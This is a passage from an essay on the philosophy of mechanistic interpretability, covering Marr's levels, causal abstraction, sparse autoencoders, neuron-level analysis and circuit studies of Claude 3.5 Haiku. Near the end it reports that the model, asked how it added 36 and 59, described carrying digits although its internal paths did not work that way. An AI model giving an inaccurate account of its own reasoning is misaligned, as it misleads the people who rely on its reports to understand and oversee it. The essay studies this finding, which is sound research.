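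They illustrate their own four-level framework with the recall of facts. The computational level defines the task. A fact has a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris, and the system must supply the attribute when given the subject and the relation. A possible algorithm scores the attributes associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then adds up each attribute's scores and picks the highest total. Suppose "France" gives 3 points to Paris and 2 to Lyon, "capital" gives 2 each to Paris and Rome, and the combination gives 1 more to Paris. Paris then wins with 6 points.

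Vilas and colleagues put a level below the algorithm for *primitives*, the basic operations that make up the algorithm's steps. Here the primitive is a key-value memory, which detects a pattern in its input and adds the information associated with that pattern. At the implementation level, a feed-forward or attention layer carries out this operation.

The extra level resembles the "mechanisms" that Marr and Poggio listed in 1976 between algorithms and hardware, and it has the same ambiguity. A key-value memory could be a more detailed description of the scoring step, or it could be the component of the model that does the scoring. Vilas and colleagues recognize the risk of confusing the two, and state that their levels of explanation are independent of levels of physical organization and of how finely one divides the network. A researcher can therefore describe the implementation in terms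 of neurons, circuits or whole layers.

### What does a language model compute?

Ku and colleagues start from next-token prediction, while Vilas and colleagues start from a task that a model performs, such as recalling facts. Neither description alone is enough to explain GPT-4's counting. If we say only that GPT-4 counts letters, we can determine the right answer but not why 29 should be harder than 30. Next-token prediction gives a reason for that difference, but doesn't tell us that 29 was the right answer.

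The function that a trained model computes may also differ from its training objective. Ku and colleagues compare the objective to the evolutionary pressures on an organism, which shape what the organism does without fully determining it. Many models have more than one objective because developers train them further on human feedback. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it responded with a caution against stereotypes. But when they asked it to match names with words, it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with office and salary. Plausibly, the associations come from training on text prediction and the caution comes from the later training on human feedback.

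There is a further difference from Marr. Ku and colleagues take the computational question to be what problem a system solves and what the *ideal* solution is, which puts them closer to the Bayesian psychologists whom Bechtel and Shagrir contrasted with Marr. For any two events, for example, the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

If the chance of rain is 50%, the chance of wind 40% and the chance of both 20%, the chance of at least one must be 70%. GPT-4's probability estimates systematically violate rules like this, in ways that resemble people's errors. Ku and colleagues treat these violations as clues to the procedure GPT-4 uses. That is a sensible way to do research, but it makes probability theory a standard of comparison rather than a description of what the system computes.

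Psychologists who study reading have argued about a similar question. According to Surprisal Theory, the difficulty of a word depends on how unexpected it is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context).

According to surprisal theory, a word with a probability of 1/1,024 (a surprisal of 10 bits) should take longer to read than one with a probability of 1/2 (1 bit). Researchers now usually get these probabilities from language models. Many regard the theory as a computational-level account, so they think it does not matter how a model arrives at its probabilities.

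Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*. They compared three fairly small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, on 3,085 sentences that people had been asked to complete. By the final layer, GPT-2 and Pythia gave very similar probabilities (a correlation of 0.92), although neither matched people's answers closely (the highest correlation with people was 0.45, for Pythia). The researchers then worked out which words each earlier layer would have predicted if the model had stopped there. The words that people chose grew gradually more probable from layer to layer in Pythia, but their probabilities changed sharply at the last step in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

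Marr expected different algorithms to compute the same function, so differences between layers do not refute a computational-level reading. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue more convincingly that a probability from a model is not a theory of what readers compute or why they should compute it. Someone who tries many models and keeps the one that best fits the reading times has chosen an algorithm without knowing what it is. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also describe an error that shifted a popular collection of reading times by one word. For years, researchers reported successful results with these data while matching a word's surprisal to the time people spent on its neighbour.

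Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' argument about theories of human reading also applies to the models themselves. The description of GPT-2 and Pythia as predicting the next token does not specify which probabilities they should assign to which words. It is about as informative as "the retina helps to find edges". Marr and Hildreth went further and gave a formula for finding edges, and they explained why it suits a world of surfaces and shadows. Vilas and colleagues' definition of factual recall is closer to this standard, but it covers only a small part of what a language model does.

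### Weights or chips

Language models run on transistors, as cash registers do, yet Ku and colleagues identify their implementation with units and weights.

Weights are numbers in a file, and different makes of chip can run the same file. The units and weights are therefore part of the procedure relative to the chip, as Rumelhart and McClelland held about their memory model, but they also carry out procedures such as "find the subject, then choose the verb". McClamrock's view of Marr's levels allows both descriptions, as long as researchers specify which procedure they mean.

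Explanations of what a model does seldom need facts about the chips it runs on, but some do. Marr noted that a shopping bill should come to the same total however the items are grouped. But on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6, because the machine rounds after each step. Two chips that group a long sum differently can therefore compute slightly different activations from the same weights. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model produces. Explaining that difference requires facts about the chips, just as explaining an afterimage requires some about the eye.

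### When does a network implement an algorithm?

A claim classified as algorithmic can still be false. Suppose someone proposes that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third to the result. Whether this is true depends on what happens inside the network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose a formal theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that in one sense researchers already know all the causes inside a network, because they have every weight and can record every activation. Researchers still lack a simple description faithful to those causes, and Geiger and colleagues place such descriptions at Marr's algorithmic level.

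The theory treats the algorithm and the network each as a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how some of them determine others. The algorithm for (a + b) + c, for example, has three inputs, an intermediate variable P = a + b, and an output P + c. The network's variables are its activations. An *alignment map* specifies which aspects of the activations stand for which variables of the algorithm.

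The simplest map gives each variable its own group of units, but this is often too simple because networks can spread one variable across units that also carry another. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two units store two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotated by 20 degrees. The inputs (1, 0) produce activations of about (0.94, −0.34), and the inputs (0, 1) produce (0.34, 0.94). Neither unit stands for either input, but rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers both. An alignment map can include such a rotation. The map must be reversible so that a researcher can change one recovered variable and then turn the result back into activations.

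To test a proposed algorithm, researchers use *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record the part of its activations that the map assigns to a variable. Then they run it on another input, called the base, replace the same part with the recorded activations, and let the network finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

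With the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes P = 3 and outputs 6. With the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes P = 9 and outputs 15. Swapping the source's P into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, which is not the correct sum for either input, that is evidence that the swapped activations carry a + b.

It is weak evidence, because these inputs cannot distinguish a + b from b + c. If the activations carried b + c, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Changing the source's last number from 6 to 9 separates the two hypotheses:

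| What the swapped activations carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and measure the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An algorithm that matches the network on every permitted swap is a causal abstraction of it. The same kind of test works for text. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for these experiments, includes a swap between "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of Spain is". If the activations taken from the Italy sentence carry the country, the model should complete the Spain sentence with "Rome".

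These swaps could also distinguish the museum's four-bit adder from the lookup table that gives the same sums, because the table has no carries to replace. While the adder computes 6 + 7, an engineer could change the carry into the fours column from 1 to 0, its value in 1 + 0. Under the carrying procedure, the answer should then be 9 instead of 13, and the circuit gives 9.

### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

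In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the method to a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. At each layer, they searched for a set of 256 directions in the activations that behaved like a given variable.

They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, a + b fitted better than the other two partial sums, though not perfectly. This is probably because GPT-2 has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third. The model seemed to move gradually from separate numbers to the total, representing different quantities for different inputs.

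If 70% of the swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right, or it could be a completely misleading account of the network, as Pîslar and colleagues observe. Requiring higher accuracy does not help by itself, because the least informative hypotheses score best. The hypothesis that the network computes a + b + c in a single step matched the network perfectly at every layer, but it does not explain how the network adds.

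Their solution is to let different algorithms describe the network on different inputs. They tried this on a second task, a set of 64 logic problems such as finding the truth value of "not (X and not Y)". In one comparison, no single algorithm perfectly described the network on more than half the problems, while a combination did so on 75%. The researchers assigned problems to algorithms according to which swaps had succeeded, so they learned where each algorithm fits but not why the network would change its method from one problem to another.

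### What unrestricted maps allow

The alignment map works like the rule that matches voltages with digits in the adder. The same circuit computed *x* + *y* under one such rule and *x* + *y* + 1 under another. Hilary Putnam went much further in 1988, arguing that if one may choose the mapping freely, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an idealized machine with a limited number of states.

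Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something similar about neural networks. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, on five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
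- At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

Most of these conditions are easy to accept. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if one ignores rounding. They are less sure of the third, which can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.

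The proof relies on the fact that a swap leaves the network in a state that comes partly from the source and partly from the base, a mixture that usually no ordinary input would have produced. The map must turn this mixture back into activations, but nothing determines which ones, so a flexible enough map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. In the example with three numbers, it could produce activations that make the network output 12, even if the network never adds a and b separately. Likewise, a network that had only memorized the museum's 256 sums could count as carrying digits.

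The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether ordinary training could find one. One of their tasks uses sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

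They tested this algorithm on four Pythia models. Only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million weights, had learned the task. Using flexible maps, they could align the algorithm with all four models, although less accurately with the two smaller ones. Interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained versions of the models with random weights, even though these had learned nothing about names or giving.

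In a simpler task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were either both matched or both mismatched. Linear maps, restricted to operations like the rotation above, worked much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher might have concluded that the relevant variables were in the earlier layers. With flexible maps, the difference disappeared, and even a network with random weights scored over 80%. But accuracy with flexible maps stayed around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough in that case.

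Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. By that standard, interchange interventions with unrestricted maps provide almost no evidence for a mechanism, because they indicated that it was present even in networks that had learned nothing.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, whereas the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout. That pattern favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task. There is also evidence that networks encode some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these. Sutter and colleagues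 therefore advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. No one has a principled way to weigh the two. Researchers faced the same problem with *probing*, an earlier method that trains a second model to read a variable from a network's activations, and they never agreed on a solution.

Another remedy is to test maps on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. This looks more promising than restricting maps in advance, because it requires no assumption about how networks encode variables. But the new material must differ substantially from the training sentences, since the maps were accurate on new sentences that resembled them.

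More careful statistics would not solve the problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) deals with testing causal claims about networks in a way that stays valid whenever the researcher stops. This can make an accuracy score a more trustworthy estimate, but the random networks scored high because of the maps, not because of chance in sampling.

### More than one perfect explanation

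Several explanations can fit even a very simple input-output map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

There are many ways to compute XOR. The XOR gate in the threshold adder combines an OR unit with an AND unit. Another way is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 logical formulas for XOR, built only from "and", "or" and "not", that a network with three layers of computation could follow.

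They looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they started from the network, removed units and connections, and kept all 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

One unit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count any activation of 1 or more as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true".

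Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm, as causal abstraction does. They took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the same network for groups of units that matched either algorithm's intermediate steps on every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with the algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

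These totals exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it, though a network might contain two copies of an algorithm. Most of the explanations also passed only the weaker test, which requires the gates to fit the units' activations but involves no swapping. The 159 alignments are more troubling because they passed the stricter test and include rival algorithms.

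It is unclear whether the problem would disappear in a large model that does many things, such as a language model. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. But they had given most of those layers only three units each, so this part of the network was about as small as the networks they had studied before.

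Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter versions of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also recommend testing explanations against several criteria at once, as Vilas and colleagues do. Researchers could instead accept multiple explanations, as long as each lets them predict and control the network. Physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

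For someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, that may be enough. It is less satisfactory at Marr's algorithmic level, where the aim is to find out which procedure a system follows. Experiments could distinguish between Marr and Poggio's two algorithms for matching the eyes' images, but XOR has only four possible inputs, so rival algorithms have few chances to differ. GPT-2's task of adding three numbers has 1,000 possible inputs, and there the results of the swaps did fit a + b better than b + c.

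## Levels of mechanism inside AI models

In causal abstraction, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it inside a network. Many interpretability researchers instead start with the network, look for its working parts, and try to find out what each part contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is mechanistic explanation in Craver and Bechtel's sense.

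If they are right, a part of a network is a component only in relation to something the network does, as the ALML neuron is a component in the worm's backing away. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied several such activities in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. For example, given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". Any part of the model that contributes to this answer is a component in producing it, even if that part does nothing when the model writes a poem.

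### Layers are stages

A network's layers are successive stages of processing, like V1 and MT in the visual system. Layer 20 is not at a higher level than layer 3 in either sense, because it does not contain layer 3 and is not the same thing under another description.

In image-recognition networks, early layers respond to edges and later ones to lines, curves and whole objects. This progression does not make the layers levels in the part-whole sense. A curve in a picture consists of short lines, but the neuron that detects the curve does not consist of the neurons that detect the lines, which only send it signals. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* nevertheless describes the way early operations feed into the final layers as a multilevel hierarchy of mechanisms.

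A network has levels of mechanism, since each layer is a component in what the network does, and a neuron can be a component in what its layer does. These levels run from the network down through its layers to their neurons, so a later layer is not at a higher level than an earlier one.

### Neurons and superposition

A neuron in a transformer is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. In the simplest design, it computes an activation from a weighted sum of its inputs, as other connectionist units do. It then multiplies a fixed list of output weights by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream. Neurons are obvious candidates for components because a researcher can switch them off one at a time.

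Many researchers nevertheless gave up on individual neurons, because a single neuron often seemed to be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responded to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons can still be components, just as the muscle in Eric's arm can contribute to both a pool shot and a handshake, but it is hard to say what such a neuron contributes on a particular occasion.

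The usual explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two random directions, which measures how much they overlap, is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so reading one direction picks up little from any other. If 30 other properties are present at the same strength, their combined interference is typically about √30/64, or 9% of the signal. The scheme works as long as only a small share of the properties are present at once.

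On this hypothesis, a neuron looks muddled because it takes part in many directions, and researchers should study the directions instead. To find them, they train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates an activation vector **x** as a bias plus a weighted sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

The bias **b** is the same for every input. Each **d**ᵢ is a feature direction, and fᵢ(**x**), which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in **x**. Suppose **b** is (1, 0), the first direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the first feature has strength 2 while all the others have strength 0. The approximation is then (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Training aims for a close approximation but limits how many features can be active at once, so almost all the strengths are 0 for any one vector.

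Rabiza describes how Anthropic used this method in 2023 to break down the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

### Parts or a new description?

"Feature" can mean a property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, or whatever represents that property inside the network. Williams and colleagues attribute much confusion to this double use. Philosophers call the property the content of the representation and whatever represents it the vehicle. A property of the input cannot be a working part of the network, so the candidate component is the vehicle, here activity along a feature direction.

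Such activity may not be a part of anything. Someone who walks five kilometres in a straight line may end up three kilometres east and four north of where they started, but the walk was not made up of an eastward part and a northward part. On a map turned to face the destination, the same walk is five kilometres straight ahead. The sum in the autoencoder's formula might likewise be a new description of the whole vector rather than a list of its parts. With 4,000 directions and only 512 neurons, one can write the same vector as a sum in infinitely many ways, and the autoencoder picks one that uses few directions.

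But components do not need clear boundaries, as the example of the synapse shows. If a later part of the network responds to activity along one direction and is unaffected by the rest of the vector, that activity has its own effects, and it seems reasonable to call it a component. A direction counts as a component only if the network processes it as a unit.

The autoencoder alone cannot show this. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that anyone who uses the autoencoder already assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions. The method will produce a list of sparse features even if the network does not work that way.

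Putting the approximation back into the network is a better test. If the features include everything the network uses, replacing the vector with their sum should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The sum was missing something the network used, but the features in it could still be real.

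Researchers can train autoencoders with different numbers of features, and a larger number gives a finer picture. Dividing "car" into many kinds of car divides the content but not necessarily whatever in the network carries it, so the finer features may not be smaller components of the coarse one. If features were parts that the network had before anyone looked, we would also want a reason for choosing one number over another. Williams and colleagues think no such reason is needed, because no decomposition is the single true one, and researchers should choose whichever best helps them understand, predict and change the network. That is a good answer to how finely to describe a mechanism, but researchers still need to check that the network responds to each direction.

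### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and presented as an example of superposition. A car detector in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over a set of unrelated dog neurons, storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the car signal there. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy for people to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were.

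Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He thinks much of the remaining untidiness comes from neurons' jobs growing during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single job.

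*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, also concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity. Part of the evidence is that most activations matter little. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9% in models that use only some of their neurons for each token, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). The same post notes that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how far this applies to models whose architecture is secret.

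Earlier studies mostly examined what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

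This is the right question for identifying components, because components are defined by what they contribute. A neuron that responds to many things may still contribute only one. Neurons also belong to the original network, so studying them avoids the approximation error that comes with the autoencoder's features. But a single neuron often contributes very little, so the component that best explains a behaviour may be a group of neurons, even if Cammarata is right about superposition.

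### Heads, circuits and pieces of the weights

Attention heads are separate by design, so researchers can test them one at a time. An induction head is a component of the mechanism that completes a repeated name, such as "Mrs Abernathy". The same head may also contribute to other things, so "induction head" describes a function of the head, but not necessarily its only one.

A *circuit* is a set of connected elements that together produce a behaviour, so it is at a level between the whole network and its individual neurons or attention heads. In one of Rabiza's examples, researchers at OpenAI traced how the curve detectors in InceptionV1 get their signals. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families and followed the connections from simple edge filters through lines to curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match their account, which produced curve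 detectors that closely resembled the originals. This result is stronger evidence than a diagram, because a misunderstanding of how the parts fit together would probably have made the copy fail.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a good account of what circuits are and how to draw their boundaries. On Craver's view, a circuit's boundary depends on the behaviour being explained, so the same neuron can belong to one circuit for curves and another for wheels. This is enough for explaining a known behaviour, but the essay began with the problem of which units training preserves or discards. Craver's view doesn't help with that problem, because training does not start from a researcher's list of behaviours.

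Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into pieces. Researchers look for pieces that add up to the original weights, such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. For example, if part of a network computes 2a + 3b, it divides into a piece that computes 2a and a piece that computes 3b. When b is 0, removing the second piece doesn't change the output.

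Baumgartner and Casini's theory would exclude pieces of weights, as it excludes the bicycle's bottom bracket, because they stay fixed while the network runs, so there is no change in them to record in a top-down experiment. One solution is to treat what a piece adds to the sum as its activity. The first piece always multiplies a by 2, but it adds 2 when a is 1 and nothing when a is 0. Similarly, a gear is undoubtedly a component of a clock, even though it keeps its shape while it turns.

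### Ablation and patching

Ablating part of a network means switching it off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Activation patching replaces a part's activation with one copied from another run. Both are bottom-up experiments, like silencing or stimulating the worm's neuron.

The top-down half of the mutual manipulability test requires researchers to supply the input and record what the part does, as they do when they collect the texts that make a neuron fire most strongly. A neuron can pass this half of the test without contributing to the behaviour, just as blood flow in the brain can.

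Patching can supply both top-down and bottom-up evidence, because it involves recording a model's activity and then changing it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found activity that represents Texas when the prompt mentions Dallas, and corresponding activity for California when it mentions Oakland. This difference between the prompts is top-down evidence. They then suppressed the Texas activity in the Dallas prompt and added the California activity, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is bottom-up evidence, and it shows more than an ablation would. If suppressing the Texas activity had only stopped the model from answering "Austin", the activity might have been needed for any answer at all, as a heartbeat is needed for completing words. "Sacramento" is the answer we would expect if the model works through the proposed steps, from city to state to capital.

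Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for saying that a network's activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. Of the experiments above, recording tests the first condition, ablation the second and patching the third.

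Redundancy can hide a component's contribution. Suppose three neurons each add 3 points to the score for "Paris", for a total of 9, and the next-highest answer scores 5. Ablating any one neuron leaves "Paris" ahead with 6, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. Ablating two leaves "Paris" with 3, and the model's answer changes. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent something related to the fact.

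One remedy is to measure the score as well as the answer, since each ablation in the example lowers the score by 3. Another is to ablate neurons in groups, but the more neurons a researcher removes, the more likely the network is to fail for reasons unrelated to the fact in question.

Experiments can also mislead in the opposite way, by giving a part activity it never has in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed the activity for opposites and added synonym activity taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language each time, but only when the added activity was about four times its natural strength, and the main experiment used six times. Under their conditions for a matched experiment, Craver and colleagues would reject this as a test of how the model normally works, just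 as they reject evidence from a neuron made to fire in a way that no tap on the head could cause. The result is still evidence that this kind of activity can change which operation the model performs, whatever the language.

Patching avoids extreme values by using activations recorded from real inputs, but a patched activation can still be inconsistent with the activations around it. The effect also depends on where researchers intervene. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found activity for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", at the line break before the second line. Replacing it there with activity for "green" changed how the line ended. The same change had no effect at any other token, because that activity normally occurs only at the line break. A researcher who tried only the other tokens would therefore have missed the component.

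### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues' account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers is among the most complete circuit studies. Given "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. No engineer designed an adding circuit for it, and its training did not require any particular method.

The researchers traced the calculation through a *replacement model* they had trained, rather than through Claude's own neurons. It imitates the feed-forward parts of Claude with 30 million new units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. To see how the replacement model reaches an answer, they drew an attribution graph, in which each point is an active feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. They removed the points and arrows that mattered little and grouped similar features by hand.

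In the graph for 36 + 59, the calculation runs along parallel paths. One path deals with the last digits. Units for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a unit for the combination of 6 and 9, which activates units for "the sum ends in 5". Another deals with rough size. Units that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a unit for "the sum is near 92". The paths then join to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

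The method taught in schools carries a 1 into the tens column, but neither of the model's paths carries anything, because the estimate of 92 is already based on both numbers in full. The estimate must be reasonably good, because if it were off by more than 5, the nearest number ending in 5 would be the wrong one.

The unit for 6 and 9 works like a row in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for having such a step. Each unit adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a single unit were to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. If g and h are the contributions of the first and second digits, then

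[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The unit would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. A network of such units needs an intermediate step before it can represent the sum, and the table of digit pairs provides one.

To check the graph against Claude itself, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of units. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This would be expected if it had added 9 to 9, since 18 ends in 8. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, and adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. Suppressing the rough-size units disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. The experiments support the division into paths better than they support any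 exact account of what the last-digit path does after a reversal.

The unit for 6 and 9 also contributes to tasks that do not look like arithmetic. It was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit's activity with that of the unit for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The same component therefore works in at least two mechanisms, one for sums and one for dates.

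The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method, including carrying the 1, but the graph for that conversation contained the same paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Because the school method and the parallel paths both give 95, the researchers needed evidence about the model's working parts to show that its description was false.

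That evidence depends on how well the replacement model resembles Claude. The researchers built the replacement units into the replacement model, and Claude may or may not have matching components. The museum's lookup table gave every sum that the adder gave but had none of its carries. The replacement model is more constrained than the table because it has to match the outputs of the feed-forward parts inside Claude as well as the final answer. The match is only approximate, so the researchers fill the gaps with "error nodes", which correct the totals but which nobody can interpret.

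The replacement model also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. The graph can show what information a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. In the experiment with opposites, an important step seems to work by changing where heads attend, and the graph doesn't show it.

A successful intervention does not always count as confirmation, because the researchers hold the activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects in those layers. After that layer, a chain of effects in the graph might not exist in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers, which do not depend on these choices. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so addition may be one of the easier cases.

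### Sketches, mechanisms and algorithms

Philosophers mostly accept that such studies offer mechanistic explanations, but disagree about what kind. Kästner and Crook proposed in 2024 that researchers study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, by looking for their functional organization. As Rabiza describes their account, the useful parts may be patterns that extend across many neurons, as long as the patterns are robust and help explain the system's behaviour.

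Rabiza considers an objection from strict mechanists, who want a full explanation to include the physical structure of the parts. A neural network is a mathematical specification, and computers usually run it as a long series of matrix multiplications. The same circuits on a chip may compute layer 3 at one moment and layer 20 at the next, so an artificial neuron need not correspond to any particular piece of silicon.

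He offers two replies. The first is that an account of a network could be a mechanism sketch in Piccinini and Craver's sense, with the hardware left out. The second is that the network could be a *functional mechanism*, which has parts with functions but can run on any suitable material. The second reply fits the 36 + 59 study better. The study's gaps concern attention and the error nodes, and a description of the chip would not fill them. It would also be odd to call the account of the two paths unfinished because it holds on more than one kind of chip.

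Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of its explanations. The explanations are about the model itself, not the larger software system around it, and they refer to things that really exist in the network. They also trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and experiments could prove them false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the faithfulness of such explanations at Marr's algorithmic level. To be faithful, an explanation must match the network's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its outputs.

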